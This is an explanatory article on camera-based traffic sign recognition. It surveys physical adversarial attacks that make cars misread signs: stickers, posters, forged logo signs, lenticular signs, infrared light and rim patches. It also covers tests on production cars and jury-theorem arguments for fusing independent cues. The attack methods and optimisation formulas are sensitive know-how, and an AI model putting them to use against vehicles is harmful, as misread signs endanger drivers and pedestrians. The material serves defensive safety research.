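# Traffic sign recognition with independent cues and sensors: robustness to noise and adversarial attack

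## How a car reads a traffic sign

Traffic sign recognition finds road signs in a car's camera images and works out what they mean. Carmakers introduced it around 2008, at first only to show drivers the current speed limit. In Europe it now forms part of a compulsory system, intelligent speed assistance, which prompts drivers to slow down when they exceed the limit. The system became compulsory for new vehicle types in July 2022 and for all new vehicles in July 2024 (Council of the EU, 2021). The technical rules, also from the Council of the EU, require the system to display the limit and provide either a warning or a speed control function. The system may take the limit from observed signs, signals sent by roadside infrastructure or map data.

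Traffic sign recognition almost always relies on deep neural networks (Pavlitska, Lambing and Zöllner, 2023, *Adversarial Attacks on Traffic Sign Recognition*). A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable parameters. Engineers set these parameters by running labelled examples through the network and correcting its errors. Earlier systems used hand-written rules about edges, outlines and colours.

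### From camera image to decision

The camera sits behind the windscreen, usually near the rear-view mirror, and the car shows the recognised sign on the instrument cluster, the central screen or a head-up display (Menon, 2026, *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)*). To recognise a sign, a detector scans the whole frame and draws a box around each region that resembles one. The software crops the box, rescales it to a standard size and passes it to a classifier, which assigns it one of a fixed list of sign types. Some networks merge these steps. YOLO, a widely used family of detectors, locates and labels objects in a single pass, while Faster R-CNN first proposes regions and then labels them, which is slower but tends to be more accurate. In any of these designs, the main classifier is the network that identifies the sign directly from the image.

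A moving car gets many chances to read the same sign. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested four production cars of model years 2023 and 2024, starting the runs about 50 metres from the sign, beyond the range at which the cars detected it. At 50 km/h a car covers that distance in 3.6 seconds, so a camera running at 30 frames a second captures at most about a hundred images of the sign, and the sign is small in most of them.

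Tracking links detections from successive frames, so that one bad frame does not make the system lose a sign. Ordinary tracking holds a result for about three seconds at most, but Wang and colleagues found that commercial systems can hold one much longer. They showed a parked car a sign for one or three seconds, hid the sign for 20 to 60 seconds, and then drove the car past where it had been. Three of the four cars they tested still had the sign stored after a full minute, in every repetition; the fourth had lost it after 20 seconds. The three cars kept the sign's type and position until they passed the spot, however long that took. Wang and colleagues call this design spatial memorisation. When a car displayed a sign also depended on the type of sign. A new speed limit appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, since the limit applies from there on, whereas a stop sign is useful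 only before the car reaches it.

At the end of the chain stands either a driver or a planner, the software that chooses an automated car's path and speed. A driver who sees a wrong limit on the display can still look out of the window. A wrong limit that feeds adaptive cruise control can make the car brake or accelerate hard, as Auto Express' *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs* explains in its account of road tests from 2026. In those tests Thatcham Research, a British vehicle safety organisation, drove three cars for a little over 4,500 miles and scored them in two ways:

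| Car | Correct limit, by share of distance | Correct limit, at the points where it changed |
|---|---|---|
| MG ZS | 91.3% | 74.3% |
| Tesla Model Y | nearly 98% | 82.6% |
| BMW i5 | 98.39% | 90.3% |

EU approval uses the distance score, with a pass mark of 90 per cent. This score overstates how well a system performs, because a car that has the right limit at the start of a long road is scored as correct for every mile driven under that limit. Both columns describe the whole system, including map data, so they cannot show how often the camera alone misread a sign.

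For the camera part, researchers rely on public image collections, whose sizes Pavlitska and colleagues list. GTSRB, the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011, has more than 50,000 images of single signs in 43 classes, and the smallest images are 15 pixels across. LISA, an American collection from the same year, has about 6,000 annotated images in 47 classes. The Mapillary Traffic Sign Dataset has about 100,000 images from around the world and 313 classes. Because GTSRB's images are already cropped, it is used only for classification, and a high score on it doesn't show whether a system could find the sign in a street scene.

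### What a classifier puts out

For each crop the classifier returns one number per sign type. Inside the network these begin as raw scores z₁, z₂, …, zₗ, which can take any value. A final step, the softmax, converts them:

pⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₗ))

The softmax outputs are all positive and add up to 1, so they have the form of probabilities, and the largest one determines the network's answer. For example, if a toy network for three signs gives a score of 5 to "limit 20", 2 to "limit 70" and 1 to "stop", the softmax turns these into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Doubling all three scores leaves the answer unchanged but raises the top figure to 0.997. Training can scale up the scores in this way, which makes the network more confident without making it right more often.

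A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is correct. When it gives signs a probability of 0.9, it should be right about nine in ten of them. The formula does not ensure this. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, warn that high probabilities do not always mean correct answers, though they offer this as a general caution, not as their own measurement. The formula also has no option for "none of these" unless the designers add such a class. If a round advertisement reaches the classifier, the probabilities of the known signs must still add up to 1, and one sign may receive nearly all of that total.

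Some errors are more dangerous than others. Gao and colleagues contrast a 20 limit read as a 70 limit, which could send a car down a street far too fast, with a school crossing read as a cycle crossing, which still alerts the driver. Each is a failure mode, a particular way in which a component goes wrong. The term also applies to components simpler than a neural network. For example, a detector that looks for octagons has a failure mode when a branch covers two of the corners.

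### How signs repeat their own message

Road authorities design signs so that people can recognise them quickly and from a distance, partly by conveying the same message in several ways. In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) sets the rules in its Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices (MUTCD). FHWA's *MUTCD 11th Edition* (2023) standardises colours and shapes so that people can promptly recognise the different classes of sign. It reserves the octagon for the stop sign and advises against mounting another sign on the back of a stop sign if that sign would stick out and spoil the outline.

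A speed limit sign has much less of this overlap, as a comparison of the two American designs makes plain.

| Evidence | Stop sign | Speed limit sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | Octagon, found on no other sign | Upright rectangle, the usual shape of regulatory signs |
| Colour | White on red, found on few other signs | Black on white, found on many regulatory signs |
| Text | STOP | SPEED LIMIT and a number |
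| What identifies the exact sign | Shape alone, or text alone | The number |

A driver can still recognise a stop sign by its red octagon when snow covers the lettering, but if snow covers the digits on a white rectangular speed limit sign, the driver can tell only that some limit applies. European speed limit signs are easier to recognise as a group because they are round with a red border, but only the digits distinguish a 20 from a 70. Differences between countries add to the difficulty. Auto.cz's *Jak funguje čtení značek v autě?*, a Czech account of how cars read signs, mentions that red borders are thicker in some countries than in others, and that backgrounds are white in some and yellow in others.

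A method that checks a sign's features against each other has several to compare on a stop sign. On a speed limit sign, it can confirm the type of sign, but it has to determine the speed limit itself from one small patch of the image and any information the car has from other sources.

### Random disturbance and deliberate alteration

Noise is any disturbance of the image that arises independently of the model that processes it. SlashGear's *How Does Your Car Know When The Speed Limit Changes?* lists the common kinds: heavy rain, snow and fog, very bright or very dark scenes, a dirty windscreen, and signs that are hidden by trees, bent or mounted at an odd angle. Faded paint, motion blur and electronic noise from the camera chip also count.

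An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model err. The alteration may be smaller than the noise the same model copes with every day, because it is chosen rather than random. Let f(x) be the class that the model gives to image x, and let y be the true class. Robustness to noise depends on the probability that f(x + n) differs from y when n is a random disturbance. An attacker instead searches for the worst case, which is any change δ within the attacker's means that makes f(x + δ) differ from y. If one pattern in a billion misleads the model, rain will almost never produce it, but an attacker with a good search method may find it in minutes. Appearance is a poor guide to whether a disturbance is noise or an attack. Pavlitska and colleagues, for example, describe attacks that imitate shadows and raindrops.

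How the search proceeds depends on what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack the attacker has the model itself, with its architecture and parameters. The simplest method, the fast gradient sign method, uses the loss L, a number that training tries to make small and that grows as the model's answer gets worse:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

The gradient ∇ₓL shows, for every pixel, whether making it brighter or darker would increase the loss. The attacker changes every pixel by the same small amount ε in the direction that increases the loss, and the effects add up over thousands of pixels. Projected gradient descent, a stronger variant, repeats this step many times and keeps the total change within a set bound.

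In a black-box attack, the attacker does not know the model's internals. One approach is to query the model, train a substitute on the labels it returns, and attack the substitute with a white-box method, hoping the attack also works on the original. Attackers of commercial cars usually have to work in a similar way because manufacturers do not publish their models. Wang and colleagues therefore built their attacks on publicly available models and then tried them on the cars.

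Either kind of attack can be digital, where the attacker edits the image file, or physical. A physical attack changes the sign, the light falling on it or the sensor, for instance with printed stickers, a cast shadow or a translucent film on the camera lens. Physical attacks are harder because the pattern has to survive printing and work from many distances and angles and in changing light. Attackers allow for this by optimising the pattern over a large set of simulated views or over photographs taken under varied conditions.

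An attack can hide a real sign, so that the system fails to recognise it, or forge one, so that the system detects a sign that is not there. Wang and colleagues call the second kind an appearing attack. A sticker that makes the system read a stop sign as a speed limit does both. In a car with spatial memorisation, hiding is harder than forging, because a single successful detection puts the real sign into memory. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect the sign, while a forging attack needs to succeed only once. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that works in half of the frames. Measured by the whole system's final output, it succeeds 0 per cent of the time if the aim is to hide and 100 per cent if the aim is to forge. The success rate per frame, which most earlier studies of sign attacks reported, can therefore overstate or understate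 an attack's effect on the whole system.

### Cues and sensors

The features compared in the two signs are cues. A cue is one kind of evidence about a sign's class, such as its shape, colour, symbol or text. A sensor is a physical measuring device, such as a camera or a lidar (which measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses). Fusion means combining the outputs of several cues, networks or sensors into one decision.

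Four cues taken from one camera can fail separately or together. A sticker across the letters may make the text unreadable but leave the outline intact. Mud on the lens or glare from a low sun can remove all four cues at once, so comparing them cannot recover the sign. A second sensor helps only if it can observe something relevant. Pavlitska and colleagues maintain that lidar and similar sensors cannot make up for camera errors on signs, because sign recognition needs camera images. That is convincing for printed digits on a flat plate, but less obviously true of an octagonal outline, which is a geometric feature.

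A map is a stored record that the car looks up by its satellite position, not a cue or a sensor. It can supply a speed limit even where the sign is missing or covered, but it can also be out of date. Hana Stolařová, who leads development of sign reading at the supplier Valeo, told Auto.cz that the carmaker decides whether the system should rely more on the camera or the map when they disagree.

That choice is a simple form of fusion, and Thatcham's results give little reason to think two sources are enough. The cars in its tests sometimes displayed limits of 5, 10, 15 and 100 mph, which do not exist in British law. Checking the readings against a list of legal limits would have caught these errors. Combining pieces of evidence that fail in different ways may give a more reliable reading than the best of them alone, depending on how they fail and how the system combines them.

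## Attacks on stop signs and other traffic signs

Whether a second cue would expose an attack on a traffic sign depends on what the attacker changed. Most published attacks alter the printed face of the sign and leave its outline unchanged. Researchers usually tested them on networks they had trained or downloaded, and only a few drove a production car past the altered sign. The results are hard to compare because some researchers counted photographs, others video frames and others complete drives.

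### Stickers that turned "stop" into "speed limit 45"

The best-known attack is Robust Physical Perturbations, or RP2. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed it to find one pattern δ that works across many views of the same sign. In simplified form, the method minimises

λ · size(δ) + print error(δ) + average over views i of J( f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(δ)), y* )

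Here xᵢ is one picture of the sign, and Tᵢ shifts and distorts the pattern to fit that picture. The loss J is small when the classifier f outputs y*, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The search averages this loss over the pictures, so it rejects patterns that work from only one angle. The first term, weighted by λ, keeps the pattern small, and the second penalises colours that a printer cannot reproduce. A mask confines the pattern to chosen areas, so it can take the form of stickers that resemble ordinary graffiti.

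The attack was white-box. Eykholt and colleagues built two classifiers, one trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA and the other on GTSRB, with the German stop signs in GTSRB replaced by American ones. In the laboratory, they photographed each altered sign at 15 combinations of distance (5 to 40 feet, or 1.5 to 12 metres) and angle (up to 60 degrees to the side). For the road test, they drove towards the sign from about 250 feet (76 metres) away at up to 20 mph, filmed it with a smartphone and classified every tenth frame.

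| Alteration | Classifier | Wrong answer sought | Laboratory views | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster of a stop sign with a faint pattern | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Abstract black and white stickers on a stop sign | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stickers reading LOVE and HATE on a stop sign | LISA | Speed limit 45 | 10 of 15 | none reported |
| Abstract stickers on a stop sign | GTSRB | Speed limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
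| Poster of a right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA | Stop | 11 of 15 | none reported |

Both classifiers made few mistakes on clean stop signs, so the stickers caused these errors. The drive-by percentages come from two video recordings per test, and Eykholt and colleagues do not give the number of frames. They also cropped the sign out of every picture by hand, which removed one of the difficulties an attack would face in a real system. When they cropped at random instead, the abstract stickers produced the intended wrong answer in 70 per cent of cases on the LISA network and 60 per cent on the GTSRB network. Counting any wrong answer, the error rates were 90 and 100 per cent, respectively.

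The LISA network generally gave its wrong answers lower probabilities than the GTSRB network did. With the abstract stickers, the LISA network never gave "speed limit 45" a probability above 0.79, and "stop" came second in 13 of the 15 views, so a system that rejected uncertain answers might have caught some of these errors. The GTSRB network gave its wrong answer a probability above 0.85 in ten of the twelve views where the attack succeeded, so the same check would have missed most of them.

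### Hiding a stop sign from a detector

RP2 targeted classifiers, and for a time detectors seemed safe from such attacks. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) took this position, and Eykholt's group shared data for the paper.

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) responded with an attack on the detector YOLO v2. Their paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, explains why a detector is harder to attack than a classifier. YOLO v2 divides the image into a 19 by 19 grid and considers five boxes for each cell, or 1,805 in total. It detects the sign if even one box yields a confident "stop". The attackers therefore searched for a pattern that lowered the highest stop-sign probability anywhere in the image. Their early patterns failed when the sign appeared in a different part of the image, so they placed and rotated the sign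 at random during the search.

They tested a poster covering the whole octagon, and two rectangular stickers at the top and bottom of a real sign. Each video began 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign. As a black-box test, they then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN, a detector they had not used in the search. The table gives the share of frames in which the detector missed the sign.

| Alteration and place | YOLO v2 (white-box) | Faster R-CNN (black-box) |
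|---|---|---|
| Poster, indoors | 202 of 236 (85.6%) | 189 of 220 (85.9%) |
| Stickers, indoors | 210 of 247 (85.0%) | 146 of 248 (58.9%) |
| Poster, outdoors | 156 of 215 (72.5%) | 84 of 209 (40.2%) |
| Stickers, outdoors | 146 of 230 (63.5%) | 47 of 249 (18.9%) |

The attack becomes less effective with each step towards real use. When the attacker did not use the detector's internals, stickers outdoors hid the sign in fewer than one frame in five. Even in the best outdoor result, YOLO v2 detected the stop sign in 59 frames. Eykholt and colleagues considered it a serious failure for a detector to miss the sign in most frames, because they expected a real car to base its decisions on the majority of frames.

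The group also tried to make YOLO v2 detect stop signs where there were none. With several copies of a small sticker on a cupboard and an office wall, it did so in 25 to 79 per cent of frames, depending on the video. The camera was within 10 feet of the stickers, and the group calls these results preliminary.

Eykholt and colleagues observed that in poor light, from far away or at a sharp angle, the fine detail of the pattern disappeared and the attack failed. This bears directly on the use of separate cues, because the camera could still make out the sign's shape, general colour and lettering, which people rely on. The researchers expected that an attack under such conditions would have to change these coarse features, for example with attachments that alter the sign's apparent outline.

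### Forged signs, logos and a sign with two faces

The attacks on stop signs started from a real sign. *DARTS* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018) showed that an attacker can also start from an advertisement or a blank disc. In the recognition system it attacked, a shape detector located circles in the image, and a neural network then classified the contents of each. The system discarded low-confidence answers, so it normally ignored round objects that were not traffic signs.

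An attacker can get past the shape detector by choosing an object whose shape it already accepts, such as a round company logo. The attacker then only has to give the network a pattern that it classifies as a traffic sign with high confidence. *Rogue Signs* (Sitawarin, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2018), the short forerunner to this work, includes an example in which the network classified a plain logo as "bicycles crossing" with a confidence of 0.59, low enough for rejection. After a small change to the logo, the network classified it as "stop" with a confidence of 1.0. It also classified a disc bearing the words "Hello, World" as a stop sign with a confidence of 1.0.

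For the road tests, the group printed posters 30 inches (76 centimetres) across and put them on a pole. They drove past at about 16 km/h, starting 25 metres away, and classified one frame in five. The success rates below are the share of frames with a detected sign in which the system gave the intended wrong answer.

| Printed sign | White-box, average of two signs | Black-box, best sign only |
|---|---|---|
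| Real traffic sign with a faint pattern | 92.82% | 96.68% |
| Altered logo | 52.50% | 32.73% |
| Blank disc with coloured shapes or words | 96.51% | 97.71% |

The black-box column makes the attack look easier to transfer than it is. In tests on digital images, where *DARTS* reports results for whole sets of examples, only 7.14 per cent of the altered signs, 14.28 per cent of the logos and 3.33 per cent of the discs misled the second network as intended. The figures above 90 per cent come from signs that had already done best in the white-box test. Both networks were also trained on the same images. The abstract of *Rogue Signs* similarly reports success "in excess of 95%", but the logo in the paper's road test had a success rate of 56.60 per cent.

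Sitawarin and colleagues also examined adversarial training, a defence that adds attacked images to the training data. On digital images, it cut the success rate of white-box attacks using altered traffic signs from 54.34 to 2.53 per cent. The network was trained on attacked traffic signs but not on attacked logos, which still succeeded in 11.42 per cent of cases, down from 85.71.

A third method uses lenticular printing and needs no adversarial pattern. As in postcards whose picture changes when tilted, a sheet of narrow lenses covers two interleaved images, so that each is visible from a different angle. The group made three such signs, including one that flipped between "speed limit 60" and "no passing", and photographed them indoors from 1.9 metres. The network classified each image correctly with high confidence. Such signs are dangerous because they can show the driver one image and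 the camera another.

In this attack all the cues in the camera image agree, because the camera sees a complete and properly designed sign. However, with the lenses in the experiment, the camera's and driver's lines of sight to the sign have to differ by at least 12.5 degrees. If the camera is half a metre from the driver's eyes, this happens only within about 2.3 metres of the sign. The attack might work from farther away on a car with cameras mounted far from the driver.

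### Projected and infrared light

*The Outline of Deception* (Ji, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews attacks that use projectors, lasers, neon light and reflected light to change how a sign looks to the camera. An attacker can work from a distance and switch the light off afterwards, leaving no trace, whereas stickers stay on the sign, where a road crew may find them. Ji and colleagues list the cost of the equipment and its dependence on the surrounding light among the drawbacks, and say that defences designed around the optical properties of such light weaken these attacks considerably.

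Drivers can notice a coloured patch of light on a sign, but they cannot see near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Camera chips respond to it unless a filter blocks it. *Invisible Reflections* (Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack in which an infrared laser, pointed at parts of a sign, makes a camera without such a filter record bright areas that a driver cannot see. The attacker doesn't need to follow a moving car with the beam, because the sign stands still. The paper also proposes a detection method based on the physics of laser reflections, which caught 96 per cent of these attacks.

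Later work made the equipment simpler. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that shines an ordinary infrared torch through a printed transparent film and costs less than 50 dollars. The film projects a chosen pattern, so the attacker can aim for a particular wrong answer without a laser. In digital and physical tests on traffic signs, the attack succeeded more often than earlier ones in bright light and across a range of distances and angles. The paper also presents a detection method that reached an F1 score of up to 99 per cent, a measure that combines the share of attacks found with the share of alarms that were justified.

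In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) built the newest variant, an infrared display whose moving lights draw a picture too quickly for the camera to separate them (persistence of vision). An attacker can switch it on remotely for a single car and change what it shows. Kühr and colleagues tested it on two traffic signs and 12 models at distances of up to 20 metres, under several lighting conditions, and report high success rates.

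They propose a filter that keeps near-infrared light out of the camera, so that it receives roughly the same light as the driver, whatever pattern the attacker has chosen. Detecting the attacks in software is harder, because a method that recognises laser reflections may well miss a torch or a display. The 96 per cent reported by Sato and colleagues therefore does not carry over to the later attacks. However, the filter does not stop attacks that use visible light, and Kühr and colleagues also built a prototype of their display in visible colours.

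### Patches along the rim

Many sticker attacks cover the part of the sign that drivers look at. Ji and colleagues argue that this makes them easy to notice, since a damaged digit or arrow stands out. Their attack puts the pattern along the sign's edge and leaves the numbers and arrows in the middle uncovered. Software first traces the sign in a photograph, and a neural network then generates a patch that fits the rim. The network is trained to make patches that mislead the classifier and match the colour and texture of the surrounding sign.

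Ji and colleagues tested the attack on four types of classifier and then on printed signs at several distances and angles. The highest success rate they report is 90 per cent. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) belongs to another recent line of work, which uses text-to-image models to design the sign's altered appearance.

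The rim patch matters for systems that compare cues because it damages different evidence than RP2 does. A text reader would still find the digits on a speed limit sign, but a detector that recognises a European speed limit sign by its red border relies on the part of the image that the attacker altered. The patch might not affect such a detector, since Ji and colleagues did not set out to defeat one and the plate keeps its physical outline. Still, designers cannot assume that attackers will leave the border unaltered.

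### Tests on production cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial sign classifier, with consistent success in real driving. It extended the DARTS approach to speed limit signs. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the tests were black-box and included a television-screen test and a drive-by test. The work shows that a commercial system could be vulnerable, but a successful attack on one car is weak evidence about others.

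The comparison by Wang and colleagues covers four cars from a list of five: the 2023 Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra and Mazda CX-30, and the 2024 Hyundai Tucson. They do not reveal which car they left out or which results belong to which car. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limit signs, and one recognised both, which gives five pairs of car and sign type.

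Wang and colleagues chose the three published hiding attacks that had already worked on unfamiliar models in the physical world. These were the detector version of RP2, *Seeing isn't Believing* (Zhao and colleagues, 2019), and *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (Jia and colleagues, 2022), which had reported success against a commercial car. None of the three had public code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt them. For each attack, they computed one pattern on YOLO v5 and another on Faster R-CNN.

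The researchers tested all 30 combinations of three attacks, two source models and five pairs of car and sign. They drove each combination three times, at 5 mph on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. They counted a run as a successful attack only if the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. Every car recognised the clean signs in every run.

Two of the 30 combinations worked, both on the same car's stop sign recognition and both in all three runs. One was RP2 computed on Faster R-CNN, and the other was *Seeing isn't Believing* computed on YOLO v5. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6 of 90 runs, or 6.67 per cent, while the original papers reported an average success rate of 51.6 per cent on unfamiliar models.

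A high published success rate did not predict success on a car. The attack by Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8 per cent, but failed on every car tested. RP2 had the lowest, 18.9 per cent, which matches its outdoor sticker result on Faster R-CNN, but it worked every time on one car. That car was easier to mislead than the research models, but its speed limit recognition withstood all six attacks.

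Wang and colleagues suggest that spatial memorisation, which keeps a sign stored until the car has passed it, may be a major factor in the low overall rate. Suppose a car has m moments on its approach at which it could store the sign, and an attack succeeds at these moments with probabilities f₁, f₂, …, fₘ. Then

hiding succeeds with probability f₁ · f₂ · … · fₘ

forging succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) · (1 − f₂) · … · (1 − fₘ)

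With a probability of 0.5 at each of five moments, hiding succeeds in about 3 per cent of approaches and forging in about 97 per cent. The group applied these formulas to printed stop signs they filmed from up to 30 metres away. The table shows the results beside those from the cars.

| Hiding attack | Combinations that worked on the cars | Frames with the sign hidden, white-box | Whole approach with the sign hidden, calculated |
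|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 1 of 10 | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| *Seeing isn't Believing* | 1 of 10 | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| *Fooling the Eyes* | 0 of 10 | 47.5% | 5.2% |

RP2's success rate fell so far because the attack worked poorly at close range. It hid the sign in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10 per cent of frames at 5 to 10 metres, and a car that stores what it sees needs to detect the sign in just one of those close frames. The same calculation raises the success rates for forging, and the forging version of *Seeing isn't Believing* reached 87.6 per cent with knowledge of the model and 64.2 per cent without. These figures are predictions, because Wang and colleagues did not test forged signs on the cars.

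Spatial memorisation cannot be the whole explanation, since the one car of the four that lacked it withstood every attack, while the car that fell for two attacks had it. The scoring may account for part of this, because an attack on a stop sign counted as a failure if the car displayed the sign in time, whether or not the car had spatial memorisation. Differences between the cars' networks probably matter as well, but Wang and colleagues could not inspect them. The formulas also multiply the probabilities as though an attack's success at one moment were independent of its success at the next, which is doubtful for a sticker that stays the same throughout the approach.

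The slow driving probably helped the cars. A car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, but only about 3 seconds at 35 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign and an attack has a 90 per cent chance of hiding the sign in each second, then by the formula the attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success at 5 mph and a 73 per cent chance at 35 mph. The low rate on the car park roof is therefore not a safe estimate for a road.

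The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2 per cent of the sign recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. This figure counts every car the five brands sold, but the researchers tested at most one model from each. They also did not test attacks that use light or attacks that change one sign into another, as the first RP2 attacks did. The study shows that stickers which work on research models usually fail to hide a sign from these cars, but those that succeed can do so every time.

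The temporary signs on the roof were not on any map, so the cars' resistance did not come from maps. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of fusion with other sources in 12 of the 13 brands whose manuals or websites confirmed camera-based sign recognition. Those 12 included every brand they tested.

### Which cues survive

None of the attacks on real signs removed the outline of the plate, and most left the message legible. This is the main reason to expect that a separate check of shape or text could expose them. Forged signs are the exception, because the attacker chooses their shape. However, a cue that a person can read may still mislead a detector, and nearly all of these attackers targeted a single network, so they had no reason to damage the other cues. The table describes the printed sign, except for infrared light, where it describes the camera image. Its last column is a judgement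 based on the researchers' descriptions of their signs, not a measurement with human viewers.

| Attack | Shape | Colour | Symbol | Text | What a person can still read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 stickers on a stop sign | Unchanged | Partly covered | None on this sign | Legible, with stickers around it | Stop, from outline, colour and text |
| RP2 poster of a right-turn sign | Unchanged | Changed within the arrow | Arrow faded | None on this sign | Right turn |
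| Poster against detectors | Unchanged | Pattern across the whole face | None on this sign | Pattern over the letters | Stop, from outline and text |
| Two stickers against detectors | Unchanged | Covered at top and bottom | None on this sign | Unchanged | Stop, from outline, colour and text |
| DARTS, altered speed limit sign | Unchanged | Slightly changed | None on this sign | Digits slightly changed | The true limit |
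| DARTS, altered logo | Round from the start | Slightly changed | Logo slightly changed | Depends on the logo | A logo, not a traffic sign |
| DARTS, blank disc | Round from the start | Chosen by the attacker | Added shapes, such as a heart | Added words in some versions | The shapes or words, not a traffic sign |
| Lenticular sign | Round from both angles | Can change with the angle | Changes with the angle | Changes with the angle | A complete sign, but not the one the camera sees |
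| Infrared light | Plate unchanged | Changed where the light falls | Changed if lit | Changed if lit | Everything, as the light is invisible |
| Edge patch | Plate unchanged, rim altered | Rim altered to blend in | Unchanged | Unchanged | The number or arrow |

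## How independence between failures raises reliability

Most attacks on real signs leave at least one cue intact, so a system that reads several cues has a chance of detecting the attack. That chance depends on how often the system's components fail together. A component is any part that gives an answer about the sign, such as the main classifier, a shape detector or a text reader. Much of the theory comes from the study of juries. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) point out in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* that the same model of independent votes applies to jurors, sensors and AI models.

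### Three components and a majority vote

Suppose three components each judge whether a sign is a stop sign, and each is wrong about a share p of all signs. The system adopts the answer that at least two of them give. If the components err independently, the probability of any combination of errors is the product of the separate probabilities. The probability that one particular pair is wrong and the remaining component is right is therefore p · p · (1 − p), and there are three such pairs. All three are wrong with probability p³. Adding these cases gives

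majority error = 3p²(1 − p) + p³

With p = 5%, the two terms are 0.7125 and 0.0125 per cent, or 0.725 per cent in total. The system gets about one sign in 138 wrong, while each component alone gets one in 20 wrong. For small p the result is close to 3p², so halving the components' error rate cuts the majority's error rate to about a quarter. When p is above one half, the majority is wrong more often than a single component, as the bottom row of the table shows.

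| Error of each component | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.725% | 0.116% | 0.019% |
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 3.3% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 29.0% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 71.0% |

Nearly all the errors of the three-component system at p = 5% occur when the components disagree. They disagree on 14.25 per cent of signs, and the majority is wrong on one in 20 of those, the same error rate as a single component. A system that accepted only unanimous answers would misidentify just 0.0125 per cent of signs but give no answer for 14.25 per cent.

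Real classifiers choose among dozens of signs, which makes a wrong majority less likely because two components that err may output different wrong signs. A targeted attack that pushes every network towards the same wrong answer removes this advantage.

### The conditions in Condorcet's theorem

The calculation is a small case of a theorem about juries that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, lists its conditions:

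- There are exactly two alternatives, one of them correct, and the majority decides.
- Every member votes for exactly one alternative.
- Each member is more likely to be right than wrong.
- All members are equally likely to be right.
- The members vote independently.

For an odd number of members, the probability of a correct majority then rises as the group grows, and it approaches 1.

Auxiliary detectors will often violate the condition of equal accuracy, because a simple octagon detector is usually less accurate than a modern neural network. Suppose the main classifier errs on 1 per cent of signs and two auxiliary detectors err on 20 per cent each. Even if all three err independently, their majority vote is wrong on about 4.3 per cent of signs, because the two weak detectors outvote the main classifier too often. The system would do better without the auxiliary detectors or with a rule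 that gave them less weight.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against assuming that votes are independent merely because no voter influences another. Two detectors that exchange no data can still both be affected by glare from a low sun, just as jurors who never speak to each other can be misled by the same witness.

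One remedy is to treat each circumstance separately. If every image has glare, the glare no longer links the errors of two detectors, and their remaining errors may well be independent. But the theorem then applies only if each detector is right more often than not in every circumstance, including glare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension, because the more circumstances an analyst holds fixed to secure independence, the more likely it is that voters are usually wrong in some of them.

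Suppose that glare affects 2 per cent of signs, that each component misreads 70 per cent of those signs and 3 per cent of the rest, and that the components' errors are independent within each group. A single component is then wrong on about 4.3 per cent of all signs, and a majority vote of three is wrong on about 1.8 per cent. As more components are added, the error rate approaches 2 per cent instead of zero, because the majority becomes almost always right without glare and almost always wrong with it.

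### When two components fail together

The correlation coefficient ρ measures how strongly two failures go together. For two components that each err with probability p, it is defined by

ρ = (P(both fail) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

The numerator is the amount by which joint failures exceed what independence would give. The denominator scales the result, so that ρ is 0 for independent failures and 1 for components that always fail together. Solving for the joint failure gives

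P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If two components each fail with probability p = 5 per cent and their failures have a correlation of ρ = 0.2, the probability that both fail is 0.25 + 0.95 = 1.2 per cent, nearly five times the 0.25 per cent for independent failures. If one component has failed, the probability that the other has failed too is 24 per cent instead of 5.

Even a correlation of 0.2 can result from heavy reliance on a common source. Karge derives the formula from a model in which each voter copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. If the leader is exactly as accurate as the voters, then ρ = π², so a correlation of 0.2 means that each voter copies the leader about 45 per cent of the time. Giving several neural networks the same badly cropped image can have a similar effect, although they do not literally copy a leader.

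For components with unequal error rates p₁ and p₂, Kaniovski (2008), in *Aggregation of Correlated Votes and Condorcet's Jury Theorem*, gives the general form:

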